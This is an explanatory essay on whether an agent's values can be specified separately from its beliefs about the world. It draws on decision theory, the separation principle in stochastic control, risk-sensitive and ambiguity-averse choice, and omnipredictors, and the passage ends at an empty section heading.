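# Can an agent's values be specified separately from its uncertainty about the world?

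## What does it mean to specify values separately from beliefs?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a machine, should choose when it does not know what will result from its choice. The standard theory describes the agent using probabilities, which represent what it believes about the world, and utilities, which are numbers that represent how much it wants each possible result. The theory treats the two as independent. Two people can agree that the chance of rain is 60% but disagree about how much getting wet matters, and hearing a new forecast does not change how much a person minds the rain.

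Separating values from beliefs is convenient, and economists, statisticians and engineers often assume it can be done. It is harder to tell whether an actual agent's values and beliefs can be separated, and the answer depends on what "separately" means.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory through a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. States are the things outside the walker's control: it rains or it does not. Actions are what the walker can do, which here means taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. An outcome is what an action and a state produce together, such as being dry but encumbered. The walker attaches a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is then the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the probabilities:

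EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(o(a, s))

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and o(a, s) is the outcome of action a in state s. Under the theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. This form of the calculation comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. It uses the same P(s) whatever the walker does, which is fine for rain because umbrellas do not affect the weather. Rival versions of the theory differ from Savage's when an action is evidence about the state.

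The encyclopedia works the example twice, with rain at 0.6 both times and two different sets of utilities.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utilities: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First utilities: leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second utilities: take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second utilities: leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The forecast and the order of the outcomes (dry and free is best, wet is worst) are the same in both versions, but the advice is reversed. The utilities must therefore specify the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The unit and the zero point do not matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes a choice.

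Some researchers doubt that a utility function can capture values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people hold values they cannot trade off on a single scale, and that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility. If they are right, a utility function is at best an idealisation of what an agent values. Even so, the question of whether values can be specified separately from beliefs is easiest to state exactly in terms of utility functions.

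### The decision threshold

Many decisions have the shape of the umbrella problem: act or do nothing, in the face of one event that may or may not happen. Let p be the probability of the event. Acting when the event does not happen costs C_false_alarm, and doing nothing when it does happen costs C_miss, both measured against the right choice in that state. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) · C_false_alarm, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p · C_miss. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

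p > C_false_alarm / (C_false_alarm + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With costs of 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss, it is 1/20, or 0.05, so the agent should sometimes act on an event it thinks is very unlikely. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

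The formula also explains the walker's choice about the umbrella. Under the first utilities, carrying an umbrella on a dry day and getting soaked each lower the walker's utility by 5, so taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 50%. Under the second, the losses are 4 and 2, and the threshold rises to two thirds. With a 60% chance of rain, the walker therefore takes the umbrella under the first utilities but leaves it under the second.

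Elkan derives a more general threshold that allows correct decisions to have costs too, and shows that the four costs of a two-way choice always reduce to this one number. The choice then depends on the agent's values only through the threshold and on its beliefs only through p.

In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a breast tissue sample is malignant. They examined thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 for sending a sample on to further review. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to weighting a missed cancer about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, and a threshold of 0.30 about 2.33 times. They also applied two sets of thresholds to the same predicted probabilities for 569 samples. With thresholds around 0.5, the classifier missed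 8 of 212 malignant samples and wrongly flagged 3 benign ones. With thresholds around 0.08, it missed 2 and wrongly flagged 48. Li and colleagues chose the lower thresholds to reach a target detection rate, not from stated weights for the two kinds of error, but by the formula a threshold of 0.08 amounts to treating a miss as 11 or 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Calibration

A threshold is useful only if the probabilities compared with it are reliable. The usual minimum standard is calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*).

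Calibration does not make a forecast informative. Suppose that over 200 days, one forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 10 of them. She announces 50% on the other 100, and it rains on 50. A second forecaster announces 30% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rained on 60 of the 200 days. A walker uses these forecasts with the losses in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which are 1 for a needless umbrella and 3 for a soaking, and so carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. With the first forecaster, the walker carries it only on the 50% days and loses 50 for needless umbrellas and 30 for soakings, a total of 80. With the second, the walker carries it every day and loses 140. Calibration also describes only averages. Gopalan and Hu point out that a disease predictor can be calibrated over a whole population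 and badly miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history.

Calibration lets the decision-maker take the forecast at face value. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, states that if a predictor is calibrated, then treating its probabilities as the true ones and maximising expected utility is the best policy, on average, among all those that use only the predictor's output. The definition of calibration refers to forecasts and weather but not to utilities, so anyone with the records can grade an agent's beliefs without knowing what the agent wants. This is a first, modest reason to think that values and beliefs can be specified separately.

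### An agent built from parts

Asking whether values can be specified separately from beliefs assumes that an agent has a distinct belief updater, utility function and planner, and that an engineer can replace any one of them. Simeone's notes contain the mathematics behind this picture. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, but cannot see the true state. If it maximises average utility, it only needs to keep the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the observation, and the planner can discard the image. Simeone calls the posterior the interface between the agent and its environment.

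A blog post, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), sketches the same design as a short program, modelled on AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general learning agent. The program runs in a loop:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Update the estimate of the current state of the world.
3. Generate a list of possible plans.
4. Use the world model, the component that predicts what will follow from actions, to simulate the future that each plan leads to.
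5. Score each simulated future with the utility function.
6. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

The post notes that any planner works with any utility function "so long as they have the right I/O interfaces". As written, the loop simulates one future per plan. A full expected-utility version would simulate many and average their scores, weighted by probability, but prediction and scoring would still be separate. The post presents the sketch in order to criticise it, objecting that step 5 assumes a ready-made function that can score any state of the world. It argues that nobody could write such a function for a complex goal, so real agents will have to learn their utilities from data.

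AIXI separates values from beliefs less cleanly than the sketch suggests. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI treats the reward function as unknown and updates its probabilities over possible reward functions together with its probabilities over possible worlds, so it has to learn what earns reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to give AIXI a utility function that a designer could choose freely. This is complicated because some of the hypotheses in AIXI's beliefs stop making predictions after a finite time, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than one. The missing probability might be the chance that the agent's existence ends, in which case the designer must decide how much value to assign to a life cut short. Or it might represent ignorance, which calls for a different decision rule.

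How a designer interprets missing probability can change which action is best. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 pays 1 per step and action 2 pays 2 per step but ends the interaction half the time, with each step's reward counting half as much as the one before. If the missing half of the probability means that the interaction really ends and that ending pays nothing, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If the designer instead treats the missing half as a defect in the prediction and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, always choosing action 2 is worth 2. The designer therefore has to decide how to interpret the agent's beliefs before installing a new utility function.

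Simeone's notes contain a similar but milder example of values affecting how uncertainty is represented. An agent that cares about the utility it can guarantee with, say, 95% probability does not need the full posterior. It can plan for the worst state in a set that contains the true state with that probability. But the best such set depends on the utility function, so the component that supplies the set needs some information about the agent's values.

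### Written, identified, changed

"Separately" can mean three things. Beliefs and values are separately written if the agent stores them as two objects joined by a fixed interface. They are separately identified if an observer can work out which part of the agent's behaviour comes from each. They are separately changed if someone can alter, train or correct one without changing the other. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

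A warehouse fire alarm could have its beliefs and values written in separate files. A learning program produces the belief file by sorting past sensor readings into numbered categories, and the file gives the probability that the present situation belongs to each. Category 3 happens to match fire. The value file sets a penalty of 1 for ringing when the true category is not 3, and 19 for staying silent when it is. The alarm rings whenever the probability of category 3 exceeds 0.05.

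An inspector now tries to recover them from a log of when the alarm rang. A second alarm has a belief file that overstates the odds of fire nineteenfold and a cost file that charges 1 for either error. Where the first alarm computes a probability of 0.05 the second computes 0.5, which is exactly its threshold, and so the two ring on the same occasions. The log cannot show whether the warehouse has an accurate alarm with a high price on missed fires or an inaccurate one that prices both errors alike. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the general point for problems with two states: any belief short of certainty, paired with a suitably adjusted utility function, reproduces the same preferences. (Savage's theorem does extract a single set of probabilities from choices, but only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state.)

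Engineers build alarms of the second kind on purpose. Elkan describes a common way to make a learning program take account of how serious different errors are, which is to change the mix of its training examples. For a threshold of 0.05, his formula keeps one in nineteen of the examples without a fire. A program that learned accurate probabilities from the thinned data would overstate the odds of fire nineteenfold, because its "probabilities" would also reflect how serious a miss is. Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data and accounting for the seriousness of errors afterwards. An inspector who could open the files of a system built that way would be much better placed than one with only the log, though he would still need records of actual fires to check the belief file.

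Then the owners of the first alarm install new sensors and retrain its belief file. The learning program sorts the readings into new categories, so category 3 now matches steam from the canteen and fire is category 5. The cost file hasn't changed, so the cost of 19 now applies to missing steam instead of missing a fire. The essay *Values* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that an agent's values have to refer to the contents of its world model, and there may be no sensible way to carry them over when the model changes.

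An agent's beliefs can be changed on their own if its reward function and the representation that function scores both stay fixed. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes a planning system that encodes images into an internal representation, predicts how that representation will change under different actions, and scores the predictions with a separate reward component. When the physics of the environment changed, the old predictor ranked a worse plan above a better one. Retraining the predictor corrected the ranking while the reward component stayed frozen. The encoder was also frozen, a step the warehouse owners failed to take, which kept the representation stable so that the reward component continued to score the same things.

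### Why people want the split

The most practical reason to separate an agent's values from its beliefs is that the agent can reuse what it has learned when its goals change. Learning how the world works takes a lot of data and computation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this reuse as a main advantage of world models, since engineers can redefine the goal or the reward without relearning the dynamics of the environment. The agent can seldom reuse everything, though. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) notes that a new goal may still require changes to the reward predictors, value functions or policies trained for the old one.

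Another reason is that people can inspect values that are written separately. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how to infer a doctor's priorities from the level of risk at which the doctor acts. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues add that nobody could reasonably demand a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy. That is a criticism of someone's values, and it can be judged without debating the accuracy of the risk model. Similarly, Wyeth and Hutter say that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may call for a "modular and user-specifiable utility function", and several designs for safe AI depend on having one.

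The split also matters when people want to know whom or what to blame for a failure. *Responsibility and blame* uses the agent's beliefs before it acted to distinguish responsibility from blame. In its example, one marksman in a firing squad has the live bullet. If he was certain that he did not have it, he is fully responsible for the death, but his degree of blame is zero. A marksman who was certain that he had the live bullet but did not has no responsibility and a degree of blame of one. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds a utility function to the agent's probabilities, so that blame can also depend on what the agent would have given up by acting otherwise. Both calculations need the beliefs as a separate input. If the warehouse alarm had stayed silent during a fire, an investigator with only the log could not tell whether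 to retrain the belief file or raise the 19.

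## When can the two provably be kept apart, and what breaks the guarantee?

The separation principle, from control engineering, is the best-known proof that an agent's beliefs and values can be designed separately. It applies to machines that steer something they can measure only imperfectly, such as an aircraft with a noisy altimeter. One engineer can design the part that estimates the altitude without knowing what the aircraft is meant to achieve, while another designs the part that moves the controls without knowing how noisy the altimeter is. Under certain assumptions, the two parts together perform as well as any design could.

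### Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

The principle holds for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems. "Linear" means the next state and the sensor reading are weighted sums of the current state and the control, plus noise. "Quadratic" means the costs are squares, so doubling a deviation quadruples its cost. "Gaussian" means the noise follows a bell curve.

The simplest case has one number for the state:

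x' = x + u + w

y = x + v

Here x is the aircraft's deviation from its target altitude, u is the correction, w is a random disturbance such as a gust, and x' is the deviation at the next step. The altimeter reading y equals the deviation plus sensor noise v. The penalty at each step is x² + r·u², where r is the weight on control effort. The disturbance has variance 1, the sensor noise has variance V, and the aim is to minimize the average penalty over a long run.

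The optimal design combines a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate x̂ of the deviation, with a controller, which applies the correction u = −c·x̂. At each step the filter predicts the new deviation, then moves the prediction a fraction g of the way towards the new reading. The engineers only have to choose the filter gain g and the control gain c.

To design the filter, the engineer solves P² = P + V for the positive number P, the variance of the prediction error, and sets g = P/(P + V). To design the controller, the engineer solves K² = K + r for K, the long-run penalty for starting one unit off target, and sets c = K/(K + r). The filter calculation does not use the control penalty r, and the controller calculation does not use the sensor noise V.

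| | Sensor noise V | Control price r | Filter gain g | Control gain c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Noisier sensor | 4 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.618 |
| Dearer control | 1 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.390 |

If the sensor is noisier, the filter gives each reading less weight, but the controller stays the same. Raising the penalty on control effort makes the controller's corrections smaller without changing the filter.

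Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, review the standard proof, which works by completing the square. In the scalar case, the average cost per step of any control rule comes to

K + (K + r) · E[(u + c·x)²]

If the controller could observe x, it would set u = −c·x and the cost would be only K. Since it has only the readings, the squared term splits into E[(u + c·x̂)²] and c² times the variance of the estimation error. Setting u = −c·x̂ makes the first part zero. No choice of u affects the second part, because the filter receives the controller's correction as an input and can subtract its effect exactly, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. In the starting case the average cost is 2.24, of which 1.62 comes from the gusts and 0.62 from the altimeter.

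Georgiou and Lindquist warn that early proofs often took this last step for granted. In continuous time, the control and the readings depend on each other, so ruling out a nonlinear controller that extracts extra information takes careful argument. The problem does not arise in discrete time, because each correction affects only later readings. According to *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019), the principle comes from the linearity and the quadratic cost, and it still holds when the starting state is not Gaussian, although the estimate becomes harder to compute.

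The LQG agent's beliefs and values are therefore separately written, and engineers can change either one alone. They are still not separately identified. Substituting the filter into the controller gives a rule that goes directly from readings to corrections:

u = (1 − g)(1 − c) · (previous u) − g·c·y

Swapping g and c leaves this rule unchanged, so an aircraft designed for a noisy altimeter and a low penalty on control responds to any sequence of readings exactly as one designed for a good altimeter and a high penalty on control. As with the two warehouse alarms, someone with only the log of readings and corrections could not tell which aircraft produced it.

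### The general version

Most problems are not linear, but a weaker form of the principle covers them. In a partially observed decision problem, the agent takes actions that change a hidden state, receives observations that depend on it, and collects rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) divide such an agent into a state estimator, which turns observations into probabilities over states, and a policy, which turns those probabilities into actions.

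In the paper's example, an agent moves along a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three with equal probability, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. After the agent moves east and does not see the goal, the estimator assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 to the four squares. After a second move east with the same result, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The calculation uses the probabilities of each movement and observation, but not the reward for reaching the goal.

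These probabilities are a sufficient statistic, so the planner can discard the rest of the history once it has them, as in Simeone's design. Because this holds for any reward defined on states and actions, one estimator can serve all such rewards.

The planner is less independent than in the LQG case, where it needed only the best guess x̂ and sensor noise did not affect its gain. In general, it needs the whole distribution and must know how informative future observations will be. Suppose a traveller is 60% sure that the hotel is to the left, and the penalty is 100 for a wrong turn and 5 for checking a map. Turning left without checking has an expected penalty of 40, so the map is worth checking. A planner that receives only "left" would never check the map, because it has no information about the uncertainty. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about policies that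 treat an estimate as the true state in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*.

Engineers still use such policies because finding the optimal one is computationally intractable in general. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse these policies can perform than the optimal one. The limit grows with the expected estimation error and with how sharply the costs and dynamics vary between nearby states. A planner that receives only a point estimate can therefore perform nearly optimally if the sensors are good and small mistakes about the state have small consequences.

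Linear dynamics and quadratic costs are not always enough for the stronger form. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies sensors whose readings depend on the product of the control u and the state x. If the reading is u·x plus noise, for example, a control of zero returns only noise, so the controller may need to apply a nonzero control to estimate the state. The LQG method does not account for this benefit of a nonzero control, so it is no longer optimal.

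Some designers also want rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs. *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification* (2021) uses such rewards, which can reward a robot for reducing its uncertainty. The planner can still work from the agent's probabilities, but the reward no longer depends only on the world. If an engineer replaced the estimator with an overconfident one, the robot would score better without having learned anything.

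Ordinary rewards have a milder version of this problem. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that their planner appears to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the estimator comes from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities it assigns are the true ones, but this guarantee holds only if the model is correct.

### A wrong model

Engineers already knew that a linear-quadratic controller with direct access to the state stays stable even if its actuator is half or twice as strong as the model assumes. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that no margin of error, however small, is guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

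His example has two state variables, one control and one sensor. Let m be the actual strength of the actuator divided by the strength that the filter assumes. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f·d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on the state in the cost function, and σ is the strength of the disturbances. When both equal 1, an actuator about 6% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. When σ is 10¹², an excess of about two parts in ten million is enough, according to calculations in the note *doyle counterexample*.

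f depends only on the objective and d only on the beliefs about noise, but the margin depends on their product, so the agent's values affect how wrong its beliefs can safely be. For example, if an engineer raises q from 1 to 100 and leaves the filter alone, as the separation principle allows, the tolerable excess in actuator strength falls from 5.6% to 1.9%.

Doyle's result is consistent with the separation principle, which assumes a correct model. Designing the two parts together for the same cost function and model would produce the same fragile controller, so the fragility comes from trusting the model, not from designing the parts separately. But Doyle's remedy does blur the division, because he suggested designing the filter with fictitious noise. The engineer then builds in assumptions known to be false in order to make the whole system safer. The engineers who thin an alarm's training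 data to account for the harm of a missed fire do something similar.

### Controllers that do not share information

*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) notes that whether the separation principle applies depends mainly on the information pattern, meaning the data the controller has when it makes each decision. The results above assume a single controller that remembers every reading and action. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem that keeps the linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise but divides the work between two controllers that do not share what they know.

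The first controller observes the state exactly and can move it, but moving it carries a penalty. The second receives only a noisy reading of the new state and acts to cancel that state, with no penalty for acting. Both are designed to minimise the average total penalty, which is the penalty for the first move plus the square of the final state. Suppose the starting state has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty for a first move of size u is 0.04·u². If each controller's action is a linear function of what it observes, the lowest possible average total penalty is 0.96.

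A nonlinear strategy does much better. The first controller moves every positive state to +5 and every negative one to −5. The second then only has to distinguish two widely spaced points, and noise of size 1 almost never causes a mistake. The average cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's move. Strategies with more levels do better still. The lowest cost among the numerical solutions in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) was 0.1712, from a strategy with seven levels.

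In this example, correct beliefs depend on values. Suppose the second controller reads 3. Its best estimate of the state is 5 if the first controller uses the two-level strategy and 2.88 if the first controller leaves the state alone. The right strategy for the first controller depends on the penalty for moving the state, so an engineer designing the second controller's estimator needs to know that penalty. A single controller avoids this difficulty because it has a record of its own actions. Bozkurt and colleagues note that its probabilities for the current state, given the full history of readings and actions, do not depend on the policy that chose the actions.

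### Risk-sensitive costs

The guarantee also fails if the agent cares about more than its average total cost. Let L be the total cost. An agent that especially dislikes large losses might minimise

(1/k) · log E[exp(k·L)]

where a larger k means more caution. For small k this is roughly the average of L plus k/2 times its variance, as Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti (2021), in *iRiSC*, explain. Such an agent still maximises expected utility, with −exp(k·L) as its utility function over complete histories. Its probabilities and utilities are still two separate objects. The probabilities of the current state, however, no longer tell the planner everything it needs.

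A courier is equally likely to be on either of two roads. On the bad road she has already lost 1, and on the good road nothing. If she minimises the average cost, she can ignore past losses and plan for a 50% chance of each road. If she minimises the exponential cost with k = ln 9, a past loss of 1 multiplies the weight of the bad road by exp(k) = 9, so she should plan as though she were 90% likely to be on it. Her evidence still supports 50%, but she cares more about avoiding further losses if she has already lost 1.

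Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2018), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization with an Application to Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision*, say the difference arises because an ordinary expectation is linear, so past and future costs can be added separately. With a general utility function over the total cost, the agent must also track the cost so far. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) therefore gives the planner joint probabilities of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. These probabilities are undistorted, but the estimator needs the cost function to compute them.

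Whittle (1981) solved the linear problem with an exponential cost. His method, as Hammoud and colleagues present it, defines a quantity called stress, which for a cautious agent is the cost minus 1/k times a measure of how improbable the noise would have to be. The controller chooses the action that minimises stress, assuming the unknown quantities take the values that maximise it.

A single decision is enough to show the effect. A filter reports an estimate of 6 for x, with an error variance of 1, and the cost is (x + u)² + r·u². With k = 0.25, the stress is

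(x + u)² + r·u² − (x − 6)²/(2k)

| | Estimate used | Action u |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, r = 1 | 6 | −3 |
| Average cost, r = 4 | 6 | −1.2 |
| Exponential cost, r = 1 | 8 | −4 |
| Exponential cost, r = 4 | 10 | −2 |

In the LQG case, raising the penalty on control did not affect the filter. Under the exponential cost, raising it moves the estimate from 8 to 10, because the agent expects to correct less of any deviation, so a large one would be worse. If the agent is too cautious (k ≥ 0.5), the expected exponential cost is infinite for every action, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

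Whittle wrote that "modified versions" of the separation theorem still hold. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983) solved the general continuous-time problem in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index* and concluded that separation fails in general. These conclusions are compatible because Whittle's method separates the past from the future, but its calculation about the past includes past costs. That calculation summarises the readings so far, another plans ahead, and a final step combines them. Bensoussan and van Schuppen's equation likewise has the same structure as the Kalman filter but includes the cost of the state. James (2012) concludes in *Information States in Control Theory* that "estimation is not separated from control", which is the relevant conclusion for anyone who wants to design the filter without knowing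 the agent's values. As k approaches zero, the filter reduces to the ordinary one.

### Caution and pessimism

An exponential cost changes the estimate because caution about losses is mathematically equivalent to a form of pessimism. Let p be the agent's probabilities, and let q be any other probabilities it might use instead. Then

(1/k) · log E_p[exp(k·L)] = max over q of { E_q[L] − KL(q, p)/k }

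KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q departs from p, which is zero only when they are equal. The left side describes an agent that believes p and dislikes large losses. The right side describes an agent that treats losses neutrally but adopts whichever belief q makes its situation look worst, after subtracting a penalty for how far q departs from p.

Suppose the agent faces a loss of 1 with probability 0.1, and k = ln 9. The left side is ln(0.9 + 0.1 × 9)/ln 9 = ln 1.8/ln 9, or 0.27. The right side can be found by trying different beliefs:

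| Belief q in the loss | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The maximum is at 0.5, where the difference is also 0.27. An agent of either kind would be indifferent between this gamble and a certain loss of 0.27.

To prove this, let q* be the belief obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(k·L) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the definition of KL shows that, for any q, the difference on the right equals the left side minus KL(q, q*)/k. That term is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the belief that maximises the difference. In the example, the odds of a loss start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by exp(k) = 9 makes them even.

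The pessimistic belief changes with what the agent has at stake, so it is not a fixed opinion about the world. If the loss were 2, the agent would act as though the event's probability were 0.9. If the agent instead lost 1 when the event did not happen, it would act as though the probability were about 0.012. An agent that really believed the probability was 0.5 would use 0.5 in every case, so offering bets on both sides of an event can distinguish a mistaken agent from a cautious one.

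The two descriptions in the equation agree about every gamble, so bets cannot distinguish them. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* presents them as equivalent accounts of the same decision rules. In one account, the agent trusts its model and is averse to risk. In the other, it is neutral about risk but fears that its model is wrong, and 1/k measures how much it trusts the model. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces the exponential form to risk-sensitive control and credits Hansen and colleagues with reinterpreting it in 1999 as a preference for robustness. So k is part of the agent's values in one account and doubt about its beliefs in the other. An engineer can still write p, L and k in three separate files.

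Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, applies Whittle's method to a central bank. A risk-neutral bank that cares only about inflation sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals its target. A risk-averse bank changes interest rates more aggressively and may choose a policy under which it expects inflation to move away from the target. An outsider who assumed that this bank was risk-neutral could easily conclude that its forecasts were bad.

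### Ambiguity

Economists face the same problem when they study ambiguity, which means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced in 1989, the agent has a set of probability distributions and judges each action by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility. If the probability of losing 1 ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 across the set, the agent values the gamble at a loss of 0.5. Whittle's agent faces a penalty that rises gradually as it adopts a worse belief, whereas the maxmin agent can use any belief in the set without penalty and none outside it.

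Even if the agent always assumes the worst within the set, the set itself may reflect its attitude to uncertainty as well as its beliefs. A person whose evidence allowed anything from 0 to 0.6, but who chose to ignore the extremes, would act on the same set as someone whose evidence ruled them out. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, considers an agent that may have imprecise probabilities, imprecise tastes, and utilities that vary with the state of the world. From its preferences he recovers a unique set of probabilities and an essentially unique description of its tastes. To do so he needs a best and a worst option that each have the same utility in every state, an assumption about values that makes the beliefs identifiable. His result separates beliefs from tastes over outcomes, but it does not show whether the set is wide because the agent knows little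 or because it is cautious.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the "smooth ambiguity" model in 2005 to separate an agent's beliefs from its attitude to uncertainty. The agent assigns weights to several candidate probability models, calculates an action's expected utility under each, and passes the results through a curve before averaging them. The weights represent its beliefs about which model is right, and the curve represents its attitude to not knowing. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two models, one in which a loss of 1 has probability 0 and one in which it has probability 0.2. A neutral agent values this gamble at a loss of 0.10, and a maxmin agent that considers both models values it at a loss of 0.20. The smooth agent values it at a loss of 0.11 if its curve is exponential with k = ln 9.

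The equivalence between caution and pessimism also holds for the weights on the models. An agent with no aversion to ambiguity would reach the same valuation as the exponential agent if it shifted its weight on the worse model from 0.50 to 0.61 and incurred the penalty for that shift. An observer needs independent evidence about the weights to tell which description is right. The 2005 paper gets this evidence from bets on which probability model is correct, and assumes that the agent evaluates those bets by ordinary expected utility.

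Larry Epstein challenged this assumption in 2010 with a thought experiment in which the agent has the same reasons to dislike ambiguity in bets about the models as in bets about the outcomes. If the agent dislikes ambiguity in both, its bets about the models no longer directly reveal the weights it gives them, and Epstein concluded that the claim to separate ambiguity from attitude was questionable. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in 2012 that the smooth model handles his examples naturally and that the separation stands. The disagreement is about whether the agent treats some class of bets neutrally, because otherwise an observer has no baseline for measuring either its beliefs or its caution.

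## Can one model of the world serve any set of values?

The separation principle assumes that the engineer already has a correct model of the world. A model learned from data is always wrong somewhere, and which errors matter depends on what its user wants. A rain forecast ten percentage points too high makes no difference to someone who would have carried an umbrella anyway, but it can mislead a walker whose threshold for carrying one is close to the forecast. For yes-or-no events, one learned model can still largely serve agents with different values, or one agent whose values change, and recent work shows that this adds little overhead.

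### Omnipredictors

Suppose the calibrated forecaster from the earlier example announces a 50% chance of rain on the 100 days when the barometer is low and 10% on the 100 days when it is not. An adviser gives recommendations instead of probabilities, and chooses them to suit the walker from that example, who loses 1 for a needless umbrella and 3 for a soaking. That walker does best by carrying an umbrella only when the barometer is low. The table shows the total losses of three walkers over the 200 days.

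| Loss from a needless umbrella | Loss from a soaking | Decision threshold | Total loss using the forecasts | Total loss following the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 60 | 160 |

The recommendations reflect one walker's priorities, so the other two do badly by following them. Each walker can apply her own threshold to the forecasts.

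An omnipredictor is a predictor that works this way for a whole family of losses. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, and Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, give the definition in the following form. Let L be a family of losses and H a class of decision rules, such as all the rules that use only the barometer. A predictor p is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in L,

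E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Here x is what the predictor observes, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The function k_ℓ turns a probability into the action with the lowest expected loss. For the walkers, it compares the forecast with the threshold. Applying k_ℓ takes no data, so a new user must know her own losses but need not retrain the predictor.

The true probabilities satisfy this definition for any L and H, but a predictor can also satisfy it with wrong probabilities. Suppose that when the barometer is low, it rains on 80% of days with a west wind and 20% of days with an east wind, and the two winds are equally common. The forecaster's 50% is wrong on every low-barometer day. Her forecast still serves every walker as well as the best rule that uses only the barometer, and only rules that also use the wind can do better.

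Limiting the competition to a class H makes omniprediction practical. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that a predictor that competes with every possible rule has to learn the true probabilities. If those probabilities can vary in any reasonably smooth way with ten inputs, halving the error in them can take about 4,000 times as much data. When the predictor only has to compete with a class of limited complexity, it can halve its error with four times as much data.

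### What the predictor has to get right

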